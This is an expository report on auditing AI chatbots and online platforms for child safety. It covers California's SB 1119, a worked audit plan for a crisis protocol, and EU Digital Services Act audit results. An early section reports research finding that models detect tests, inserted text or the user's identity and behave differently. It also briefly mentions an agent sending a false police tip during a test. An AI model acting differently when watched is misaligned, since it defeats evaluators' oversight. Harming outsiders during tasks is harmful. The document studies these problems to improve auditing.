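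Training records can sometimes greatly shorten the search. Half of the *AuditBench* models learned their behavior from 40,000 invented documents describing it, and an auditor who could read those documents would hardly need to question the model. But in a commercial model, the relevant text may be scattered through an enormous data set, or the behavior may come from the way the company rewarded answers during training. The records are more useful for narrow questions. An auditor can check whether the test questions were in the training data, which would make good results meaningless, or test earlier saved versions of the model to see when a behavior first appeared.

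### Models that recognize the tester

A test is a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognizes the test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by the MATS research program and Apollo Research, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations. Recognizing a test can bias the results in either direction. A model might behave more safely in order to pass, or, as Abdelnabi and Salem point out in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, it might comply more readily with a harmful request because nobody seems likely to get hurt.

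Models can also detect when a tester has written part of their side of a conversation, which testers sometimes do to see how the model continues. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5, when prompted to look for such insertions, detected 9 to 35 percent of those that went against its preferences, with no false positives.

In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that the user's identity can matter too. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The models learned who the user was from details such as an email address, which Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, normally passes to them.

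The average effects were small. Compared with its responses to ordinary Americans, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident with well-known AI figures that it would follow through on its own decisions, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. It also graded their answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale, but on average refused borderline requests about as often. The invented colleagues produced weaker shifts in the same direction, which suggests the employer accounts for part of the effect.

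Some individuals made a much larger difference. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to show suspicion when a borderline request came from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more likely when it came from the linguist Emily Bender. In a separate comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence in their own behavior when the user was Askell.

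A shift of one or two points is smaller than the sampling error in many tests, so these results are no reason to discard earlier evaluations. The tasks did not include long conversations or child safety, where the effect could be larger or smaller. Auditors should worry more about how hard the effect is to notice. In the main experiment, the models' visible reasoning mentioned recognizing the user in 0.84 percent of trials and being in a test in 1.5 percent. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said "We don't really know how to solve it as a field" in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026).

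An auditor can reduce the problem by testing from accounts with ordinary names and email addresses. Repeating some tests under the auditor's own name would show how much the product's responses change when the auditor is identifiable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors also need to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt was not convinced, because random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. That is a good reason to keep running tests, but auditors still need real conversations to check them. If Pellow's chatbot replies unsafely in 2 percent of test conversations about self-harm and 8 percent of real ones, then either the tests are too easy or the chatbot responds more safely when it detects a test.

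### When the test would be a crime

An auditor of an image generator needs to know whether it can produce child sexual abuse images, but a tester who asks for one may break the law if the generator produces it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) explained in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme'* (2025) that British law made such products difficult to test because testers could commit an offense by inadvertently creating an illegal image.

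Since June 29, 2026, section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed the government to make regulations that give authorized testers a legal defense. Under such regulations, they could test whether a technology was made or adapted to produce illegal material, or could be used to produce it. The power covers child abuse images, instructions for abusing children, extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults. The government can attach conditions to an authorization, charge fees for it and withdraw it.

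However, section 111 will give testers a defense only once the government has made the regulations and authorized those testers. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have made any regulations. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities like the IWF as possible testers. An audit firm would need its own authorization or have to rely on someone else's results, possibly those of the developer it was auditing.

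The same law makes it an offense to make, possess or supply a tool for generating child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offense had not come into force by August 2026. It has its own defenses, including one for people who help Ofcom, the British communications regulator, with its online safety work. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* adds that the testing power could let suitable organizations possess these tools to find out what the tools can do.

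Without an authorization, an auditor can gather indirect evidence. The company's records should show whether it screened its training data for abuse images and how it dealt with past reports. With legal advice, the auditor may be able to test the filter for text prompts while the image generator is switched off. But none of this rules out that the generator can produce such images, so the audit report should make clear that nobody tested whether it can.

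### Keeping tests from harming outsiders

Tests of AI agents, which can act on websites and other computer systems, may affect people who never agreed to take part. A wrong network setting exposed real systems to Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In another company test, Claude sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

These incidents suggest some precautions. An auditor should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before a test starts. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the latter may leave something out, as Anthropic's left out web forms. If a test needs the live internet, someone with the power to stop it should watch it and know how to contact anyone it affects.

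Tests on social networks and chatbots need similar care. In the Instagram study, the researchers controlled both the adult account that sent messages and the teenage accounts that received them, so no real teenager was involved. At Pellow, a simulated suicidal teenager could occupy a trained employee while a real teenager waits. The auditor could run most conversations on a copy of the product that does not alert staff, and use the live service only for a few drills when extra staff are on duty.

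## Child safety audits of chatbots and online services

On September 10, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which regulates companion chatbots that children use. It requires operators to assess risks and adopt specific safeguards, and requires the largest operators to undergo independent child safety audits. The law is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. A lawsuit over his death alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help.

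### Who has to comply

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the law defines a companion chatbot by what the product can do, regardless of how the company markets it. A chatbot qualifies if it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as virtual friends.

Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. In apps, they can mostly rely on an age bracket from the phone's operating system. On the web, they will need another method, such as estimating age from a photo of the user's face. California's draft rules on age checks don't accept a user's own statement of their age.

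Under SB 1119, an operator that bars children only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it doesn't allow users under 18. Character.AI, a companion app that several families have sued, has also announced a ban on minors. The bill doesn't require anyone to audit these companies' age checks, although a weak check would let children in without any of the other safeguards.

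### Covered harms and the risk assessment

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists four "covered harms" that a child's use of a chatbot might cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- illegal discrimination

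A company might use the phrase "a reasonable child" to argue that a chatbot which made a lonely 13-year-old dependent on it would not have harmed an ordinary child. The phrase doesn't appear in the part on physical harm, which includes suicide and self-harm. For emotional harms, an auditor should check whether the company considered vulnerable children.

From July 1, 2027, an operator must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarize the results of "any evaluation" of each covered harm, describe the methods, and name any child safety experts who helped develop new methods. The word "any" leaves some doubt about whether an operator must evaluate every covered harm or only report the evaluations it chose to run. An operator that used only publicly available benchmarks must explain why. This rule is sensible because a model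 may have seen public test questions during training. The operator must also take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it identifies.

### The crisis protocol and other safeguards

Operators that allow children must have a documented crisis response protocol. Its stated purpose is to reduce the risk that the chatbot will promote suicide or self-harm to a child. The protocol must include timely support with a clear referral to a crisis service. A further duty applies once the operator decides that a threat of suicide or self-harm is both credible and imminent. It then has to take at least one of two steps. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could put the child in serious danger, and tell the child so. Or it can give the child a direct connection to 988, the American crisis line, or an equivalent service.

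Several default settings also apply to children, and only a parent can change them:

- The chatbot doesn't carry information from one conversation into later ones, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use is at most two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots.

These settings stay in place if no parent has linked an account. An auditor can check them easily by testing whether a session ends after an hour.

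The duty to take "reasonable measures" against 14 kinds of chatbot behavior is harder to audit. These include expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattery "disproportionate to the context". A chatbot could occasionally flatter a child even if the operator had taken reasonable measures, so one bad conversation doesn't prove a violation. The auditor also needs to know how often the behavior occurs and what the operator did to prevent it.

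### What the audit must cover, and who sees it

The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before the operator first makes a chatbot public, if that is later. A chatbot already on the market could run for 18 months under the new duties before anyone audits it. Further audits follow every two years. An operator also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification, but only if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This gives the operator a reason to conclude that the risk has not increased. At the next regular audit, the auditor should reexamine the modifications the operator judged not to increase the risk.

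Until 2032, the audit requirement doesn't apply to operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. The California Legislature's *SB 1119*, an analysis of an earlier draft, cites an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps in active use worldwide. Most of them probably earn far less than $500 million. Operators below the threshold will still have to write risk assessments and crisis protocols, but they won't have to have them audited before 2032.

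The operator must give the auditor access to all documentation "reasonably necessary" for the work, and must keep that documentation for as long as the chatbot is in use and five years afterward. To protect trade secrets, privacy or security, the operator may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read everything on its premises. The law doesn't mention staff interviews, access to the model or tests by the auditor. The report must document the testing of the operator's safeguards, but the operator could have done all the testing itself. An auditor who wants more access should have it written into the contract before starting.

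The report describes the operator's policies for each requirement, whether the operator followed them, any material deviations, and which senior staff are responsible. Few people will read the full report, but the operator must send a summary to the state's Attorney General within 30 business days of receiving it. A company officer attests that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days, the operator also posts a "high-level summary" on its website. The Attorney General can demand the full report "for cause" and use it for enforcement, but must keep it confidential. The operator may make reasonable redactions before handing it over.

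The operator therefore writes both summaries. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor confirm a company's summary is fair, but SB 1119 has no such step. If an auditor found that Pellow had nobody reading alerts at night, Pellow might write that the auditor "confirmed an established crisis protocol and identified opportunities to strengthen overnight coverage". That would be accurate, but a parent would learn little from it, and the Attorney General might see no reason to request the full report.

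Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of the law and $15,000 for an intentional one. It is unclear how many children would count as affected by a missing audit. Families can sue over actual harm caused by a failure of the main safeguards, including the crisis protocol and the default settings, but not over a missing audit.

### Two versions of the audit rules

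SB 1119 contains two versions of its section on audits, and only one can take effect. The shorter version applies if AB 1405, a separate California law about AI auditors, is in effect by January 1, 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026. California laws normally take effect on the following January 1, so the shorter version should apply.

Some of the law's notable rules differ between versions. For example, the legislature's official digest of SB 1119, which CalMatters reproduces, describes a lead auditor who certifies the audit results under penalty of perjury. Only the longer version includes this certification.

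| Subject | Longer version of SB 1119 | Shorter version with AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury | Auditor signs a statement that the audit met AB 1405's requirements |
| Payment | Operator may pay the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the result | Reasonable payment is not a conflict by itself; no explicit ban on payment that depends on the result |
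| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Auditor may have no interest or relationship likely to impair its independence |
| Earlier work | No specific rule | Auditor may not review its own work, or assign people who held a relevant job at the operator in the past 12 months |
| Details of the audit in the report | Staff, conflicts of interest, methods and information reviewed | Scope, results, possible remedies, and gaps in evidence or access |

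AB 1405 is better in some respects. An auditor who could not test the live chatbot would have to report this if it left a material gap in the evidence. The ban on reviewing one's own work would stop a firm from designing Pellow's crisis protocol and then auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from working for the auditee for 12 months after an audit, but the final version only bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit.

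The timing also appears to leave a gap. AB 1405's independence rules apply to registered auditors, and nobody has to register until January 1, 2029, which is also the deadline for the first child safety audits. A company could finish its first audit in 2028 with an unregistered auditor. The only explicit independence rule would then be SB 1119's definition of a child safety audit as the work of an "independent third-party auditor". Companies and auditors could avoid the problem by following AB 1405's rules early. Licensed accountants already have professional independence rules, and AB 1405 lets them follow those instead of its own.

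Neither law specifies whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance, so the public summary should state the level.

### An audit plan for the crisis protocol

Suppose Pellow's revenue has passed $500 million and it hires an auditor to examine its crisis protocol for January to June 2028. The auditor first has to turn the law's wording into criteria, because "timely" and "as soon as practicable" set no specific time limit. Besides the 15-minute rule for staff, Pellow's protocol now requires the chatbot to show the crisis line in its next message. If the employee who reads the conversation judges the threat to be imminent, Pellow must notify a linked parent within an hour. Pellow set these limits itself, so the auditor should ask clinicians whether they are reasonable and state in the report that the company chose them.

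| Evidence | What the auditor examines | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Every version of the protocol in force during the period; the definition of an imminent threat; the risk assessment; the published child safety policy; staff rotas | Pellow had a protocol throughout, it covered each step in the law, and it matched what Pellow told the public |
| Case files | 300 random alerts from children's accounts; every case rated imminent; every complaint or police request about self-harm | Whether staff and software followed the protocol in these cases |
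| Figures | The filter's recall; the slowest response times; the number of crisis referrals Pellow reported to the state | How often the protocol fails across the whole service, and whether the reported count is correct |
| Tests | Simulated teenagers with and without a linked parent; long conversations; the crisis-line button on each type of device | What the chatbot says and does now in those situations |

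An auditor can find a flaw by reading the documents, before opening any cases. For example, a protocol that automatically messages the parent whenever a threat is imminent would violate the law, because it makes no exception for a child whom the message might endanger. The auditor would look for instructions covering this exception, then test them with a simulated teenager who writes that her father hits her when she talks about her feelings.

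If the crisis line appeared after all 300 randomly chosen alerts, the auditor could be fairly sure that it appears after more than 99 percent of all alerts. Because Pellow's filter misses most conversations about self-harm, the auditor also has to sample conversations without alerts.

The decision that a threat is imminent needs particular attention, because the duty to notify a parent or provide a direct connection begins only when the operator "determines" that such a threat exists. A company with a very high threshold will have few of these cases and could handle all of them perfectly. Suppose that Pellow had 12,000 alerts from children's accounts and rated 120 of them imminent. The auditor gives clinicians a random sample of 200 of the other 11,880, and they judge that 4 were imminent too:

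Missed cases ≈ 4 ÷ 200 × 11,880 ≈ 238

Share recognized ≈ 120 ÷ (120 + 238) ≈ 34 percent

This assumes that Pellow was right about all 120. With only 4 cases in the sample, the number of missed cases could plausibly be from about 65 to 600, so Pellow may have recognized between 17 and 65 percent of the imminent threats. Even 65 percent would be a serious finding. Pellow might reply that it broke no rule, since it never determined that the missed threats were imminent. The auditor should report the estimate anyway and let the Attorney General decide whether a protocol with such a threshold meets the law.

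The auditor can also use the logs to recount the crisis referrals that Pellow reports to the state under SB 243, California's earlier chatbot law, and to check how Pellow counted users who saw the crisis line more than once.

The auditor also needs to read the chatbot's replies. Staff could answer every alert within 15 minutes while the chatbot agreed with a child that life was hopeless, and the protocol's stated purpose is to prevent such replies. Long conversations are especially important to check, because a safeguard that works in the first message may fail in the two-hundredth.

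An auditor might reasonably conclude that Pellow established a protocol and followed it during the day, but often missed the protocol's deadlines at night and failed to recognize many imminent threats. The audit wouldn't establish whether the protocol prevented any self-harm. Pellow could get closer to an answer by randomly assigning users to see either the current crisis-line button or a new design, and comparing how many in each group reach a counselor.

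### How the audit rules changed

Early versions of California's SB 243 required third-party audits of companion chatbots, but State Assembly amendments removed the requirement in 2025, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, says legislators removed it after the industry explained the costs and the risk of exposing confidential information. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 that October. He vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors using chatbots. That bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations.

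In early 2026, OpenAI joined Common Sense Media, the sponsor of AB 1064, in proposing a ballot measure that would have regulated OpenAI and included risk assessments and audits. *SB 1119* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes opposition from child safety and civil society groups. One of them, Children Now, wrote that the measure "contained numerous loopholes". OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the campaign, and legislators used the measure's framework as a starting point for SB 1119 and a parallel bill.

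The draft of SB 1119 that the committee examined had much stronger audit rules than the final law. It required an audit every year. The Attorney General would have written regulations on auditors' eligibility, independence and methods, received every full report, and published an annual report about the audits. Researchers could have applied to study anonymized audit data. The required risk assessment also had to cover the likelihood of each harm, differences between age groups, and data from actual use, none of which are in the final list.

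Legislators then removed the Attorney General's annual report and added the signature under penalty of perjury. In the last round of changes, they also dropped the requirement to submit every full report to the Attorney General. Some summaries of the law are outdated. GovBuddy's summary, marked as verified on September 15, still describes annual risk assessments and an annual public report by the Attorney General, but the final text on the same page contains neither.

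Forlini reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the negotiations, which one source called intense at times. The source could not disclose which points were the most contentious, so it is unclear who secured the changes to the audits. The changes match what business groups had asked for. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce did not want the Attorney General to define the role of audits, and TechNet objected to giving the reports to the state.

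The loss of the annual public report may matter most, because the Attorney General could have used it to compare companies and show, for instance, that one recognized far fewer imminent threats than its rivals. Under the final law, a researcher or journalist could collect the public summaries from each company's website, but the companies can choose what to emphasize and don't have to use the same measures.

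### Objections from business groups

The Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued that audits are burdensome and ineffective, and that European law has led to expensive, continuous auditing. The final version of SB 1119 reduces the burden by letting an operator commission one audit for a set of comparable chatbots, or reuse an audit done under another law if its scope is substantially similar. The cost also looks manageable. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lowest level of audit for a frontier developer costs up to $600,000. A child safety audit is different, but at that price it would cost the smallest company covered about 0.1 percent of one year's revenue.

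TechNet's more serious objection is that outside audits don't necessarily make products safer than strong internal evaluations do. TechNet is right that an audit doesn't guarantee better outcomes, but parents and regulators can't judge a company's internal evaluations without an outside check. TechNet also complained that legislators were adding duties before anyone knew whether SB 243 worked. The first audits happen late enough to partly address this, since companies begin reporting under SB 243 in July 2027.

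The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, warned that audits would cost small companies disproportionately more. Legislators responded with the $500 million threshold, which exempts smaller companies completely until 2032. This goes too far, because a small company can have a popular and dangerous chatbot and fewer staff to notice when something goes wrong. A cheaper requirement, such as an outside check of the crisis protocol alone, would protect more children than a complete exemption.

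### Objections from child advocates and privacy advocates

Several supporters of the bill considered it too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and a group called Parent Collective wanted California to borrow from a New York bill based on AB 1064. A teachers' union asked for a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The final law prohibits chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child or claiming a special understanding based on a unique relationship, but it does not ban simulated friendship as such.

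The law also limits what these audits can find, because the auditor measures the company against it. If a chatbot acts as a child's best friend without breaking any specific rule, the auditor has no basis for reporting a violation, even if child psychologists consider the design harmful. Outside groups can choose their own criteria, so Common Sense Media can give such a chatbot a poor rating, and researchers can publish tests like those of Instagram's Teen Accounts.

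Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, asked for audits every two years instead of every year and for protections that cover adults as well as children. The legislature accepted only the first request. The more basic protocol that SB 243 requires still covers adults in crisis, but no auditor has to check it.

Privacy can also conflict with auditing. The July draft would have put children's accounts in an "ephemeral mode" by default and permanently deleted each conversation within 48 hours. This would have protected children if the operator were hacked, but it could have destroyed most of the case files an auditor needs. The final law instead limits the chatbot's memory. It also requires operators to preserve certain conversations for at least three years when they have notified a parent of an imminent threat, or know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

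It may not apply when the operator only connects a child to a crisis line and never learns what happened next. Conversations that the filter missed are even less likely to be kept, although the auditor needs them to calculate how much the filter missed. An operator could keep a small random sample of children's conversations for this purpose, with names removed, and let the auditor read it only on the operator's premises.

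## What mandatory audits have produced: online platforms and hiring tools

California's first child safety audits of chatbots are not due until 2029, but other laws have required audits for several years. The largest record comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), under which 19 online services published their first audit reports in late 2024. New York City has enforced a similar requirement for hiring software since 2023.

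### The European audit rules

Article 37 of the DSA requires a yearly audit of every online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first year's audits. They range from simple tasks, such as giving authorities a contact address, to very broad duties. Under Article 28, platforms that minors can use must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. Articles 34 and 35 require companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include illegal content, threats to elections and harm to mental health (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

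The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). The auditor must reach a conclusion on each duty with reasonable assurance, and the conclusion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Before choosing any tests, the auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, which has three sources:

- Inherent risk comes from the service itself and the people who use it.
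- Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch an error.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it.

If Pellow fell under the DSA, its many teenage users would raise the inherent risk and its unstaffed night shift would raise the control risk. The auditor would then have to do more to keep the detection risk low.

Auditors get much better access than under California's chatbot law. The company must give them access to all necessary data, including personal data, and to its staff, premises and test environments. Tests can include simulated users, attempts to defeat a safeguard, and automated collection of data from the live service. For Article 28, auditors should find out how minors use the service, whether its age checks work, and whether the company detects behavior likely to harm minors.

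If the result is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The company then has a month to adopt an implementation report. It can reject a recommendation but must explain why and describe any alternative measures. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. The auditor cannot impose penalties, but the Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

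ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which will be new to this system, have until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. That date fits the DSA's four-month grace period better than the end-of-November deadline Stanciuc reported. Their first audit reports should therefore be complete by about the end of 2027 and public by about March 2028.

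### What the auditors concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of the reports. Its counts are useful, but KPMG audits some of these services, so it is not a neutral judge of auditors. The analysis covers 23 services that published reports in 2025. Two others, the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published theirs by December 2025.

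The overall opinions are not very informative, because a service can fail overall on a few minor duties. In 2024, every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion, while Snapchat's was positive with comments. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative, and the table shows four of them for 2025.

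| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, and how to appeal (Article 16.5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors (Article 28.1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

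Companies did worst on the duty that is easiest to check. An auditor can look up when a company sent a notification and whether it explained how to appeal. There is no comparable test for whether a company has done enough to protect minors or reduce systemic risks, so the low share of negative conclusions on these duties may reflect the auditors' caution as much as the companies' conduct.

Across all duties, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72 percent in 2024 to 79 percent in 2025, and the negative share fell from 11 to 6 percent. KPMG calls this a steady improvement. Companies probably did fix some problems, but the percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor gives negative conclusions on 10 of 100 duties and the next year declines to conclude on 5 of those 10, the negative share falls to about 5 percent (5 out of 95) even if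 the company has changed nothing. The group of services also changed, because four were publishing audits for the first time.

Wikipedia's results are another reason for caution. It had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any service in 2025, with the same auditor. The auditor gave one result for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that result to every duty within the article, so one failure could count several times.

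Audit methods also varied. An auditor can test a company's controls, examine the results directly (called substantive testing), or do both. Auditors used all three approaches for Article 28, which covers the protection of minors, so two positive conclusions on it can rest on quite different evidence. The reports did not consistently disclose which method the auditor had used for each duty.

Some findings are still specific and useful. Platforms must alert the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. Auditors found significant delays in passing on such cases, slow manual sorting, and keyword lists that missed threats. These are the same kinds of weakness as in Pellow's crisis protocol, and the companies might not have disclosed them without an audit.

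### X, Meta and Pornhub

The consulting firm FTI audited the social network X for the year to August 2024. FTI's findings, in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), show the value of testing a company's statements. X told FTI that its tool for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but FTI found that it worked worldwide, which broke no rule. FTI also found that X seemed to enforce its rules differently for "verified" accounts and those with many followers.

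FTI could not gather enough evidence to determine whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively, which is a serious gap in an audit of a social network. It also concluded that X did not have to simplify its terms for children, relying on X's statement that about 3 percent of its users were minors. If that figure is based on the ages users enter themselves, it will miss children who entered a false age.

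FTI described reasonable assurance as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate for its likely benefits. It said it used this definition "absent any other", but the Commission's rules define the term as a "high but not absolute" level of assurance. FTI's definition could justify much less audit work than the Commission's.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 audit reports and found that FTI was the only auditor in the first year to give negative conclusions on systemic risks. FTI concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the data risks but did not produce it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticized X for treating this policy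 purely as a safeguard, since leaving the posts online could also create risks.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks. It argued that the law was unclear and that the Commission, which was already investigating X, might disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO instead of FTI for the second year. BDO gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation, and KPMG's analysis shows no negative conclusions for X on any individual duty that year. The number of negative conclusions alone therefore misleadingly suggests that X had improved greatly.

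Changing auditors is legal, and some EU rules for other audits require it from time to time. Of the 19 services audited in both years, only X and the marketplace AliExpress changed auditors. Albert suggests that X chose a firm it could expect to withhold its opinion. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Meta's first audit looked much better. MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles* reports full compliance on more than 90 percent of the provisions examined. Meta (2024) described five findings across Facebook and Instagram where it had not fully met a requirement. Meta did not explain in its public ad library why it had removed some ads, and Facebook Dating gave users no way to turn off recommendations based on their activity. The other three findings concerned missing details in its transparency report. The auditor gave no conclusion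 on systemic risks for either platform, so the 90 percent figure is not evidence that Meta was managing those risks.

Pornhub received one of the clearest negative results on child protection. In its latest risk assessment, it again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that the auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The audit put this judgment on the public record, but Pornhub had still not introduced the checks a year after the first negative conclusion.

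FTI wrote the critical reports on X and Pornhub. Two clients are too few to show whether FTI is stricter than other auditors or had clients with worse practices. A regulator could find out by giving the same evidence to different auditors, a test that Brundage and colleagues suggest.

### Companies set many of their own benchmarks

Under the Commission's rules, auditors should base their criteria on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance. If the company meets its benchmarks but the auditor has reservations about them, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments". Suppose Pellow's benchmark is to review every self-harm alert within 24 hours, and it always does. An auditor who considers 24 hours far too slow could still conclude "positive with comments". Some of the many "positive with comments" results on systemic risks may hide such disagreements.

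Albert found that auditors mostly checked procedures in the first year. They looked at whether a company had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a measure to address it. For example, companies must assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer policies on when to do this. In these recommendations, no auditor named a feature that the company should have assessed but didn't, which would have required deciding what "critical" means.

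This caution is defensible because the duties were new and neither courts nor the Commission had explained what would satisfy them. An auditor who invented a standard might have been unfair to the company. The defense is now weaker for child protection, because in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on Article 28, which give auditors a benchmark that the companies did not write. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their practices with these guidelines.

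Other researchers have focused on whether auditors checked the companies' published data. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examis the 19 reports from the first year and finds significant problems with how auditors verified transparency practices. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) checks Instagram's data more directly by comparing its transparency reports, its entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions, its first risk assessment and its audit reports. If two sources give different numbers of suspended accounts, there may be a problem with the data or with the company's oversight of it. Auditors could use this check on every platform, and they have the internal records to find out why the numbers differ. Matching numbers would not prove the data accurate, however, since both sources could draw on the same faulty log.

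### The auditors compared with the Commission

The Commission's investigations sometimes cover the same duties as the audits, so they provide a partial test of the audits. In the table below, "no conclusion" means the auditor declined to judge whether the company complied. A preliminary finding is an allegation that the company can still contest.

| Service and subject | Auditor | Commission |
|---|---|---|
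| X: public library of advertisements | X cited its audit in its defense | Breach found in December 2025 |
| X: systemic risks | Negative in 2024; no conclusion in 2025 | Still investigating in December 2025 |
| Facebook and Instagram: reporting illegal content and appealing decisions | Not among the five problems found in 2024 | Preliminary findings in October 2025; binding commitments in November 2026 |
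| Facebook and Instagram: scam advertisements | No conclusion on systemic risks in 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach in December 2026 |
| TikTok: recommendations that may harm mental health | No conclusion on systemic risks in 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach in November 2026 |
| AliExpress: illegal and unsafe products | No conclusion on systemic risks in 2024 | Fined €550 million |

The audits gave little warning of these cases, mainly because auditors usually stayed silent once an investigation had begun. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors to refrain in many cases from judging compliance with duties that the Commission was investigating. It said this was because the Commission might have important evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts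 them.

The stated reason is not very convincing. Auditors never see all the evidence that might exist, and they can make clear that a conclusion rests only on what they examined. FTI did this with X. Daniel Holznagel, whom Albert cites, doubts that the law allows auditors to withhold an opinion on these grounds. The practice also means, perversely, that a company under investigation can go for years without an independent conclusion on the duties that most worry the regulator.

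The case against X shows that a company cannot rely on an audit as a defense. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found that X's "verified" checkmarks deceived users, that its advertisement library was hard to search and unreliable, and that it obstructed researchers' access to data. X cited the conclusions of its independent audit when defending the library, but the Commission still found a breach. It fined X €120 million for the three violations. In July 2026, it approved X's plan to correct its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

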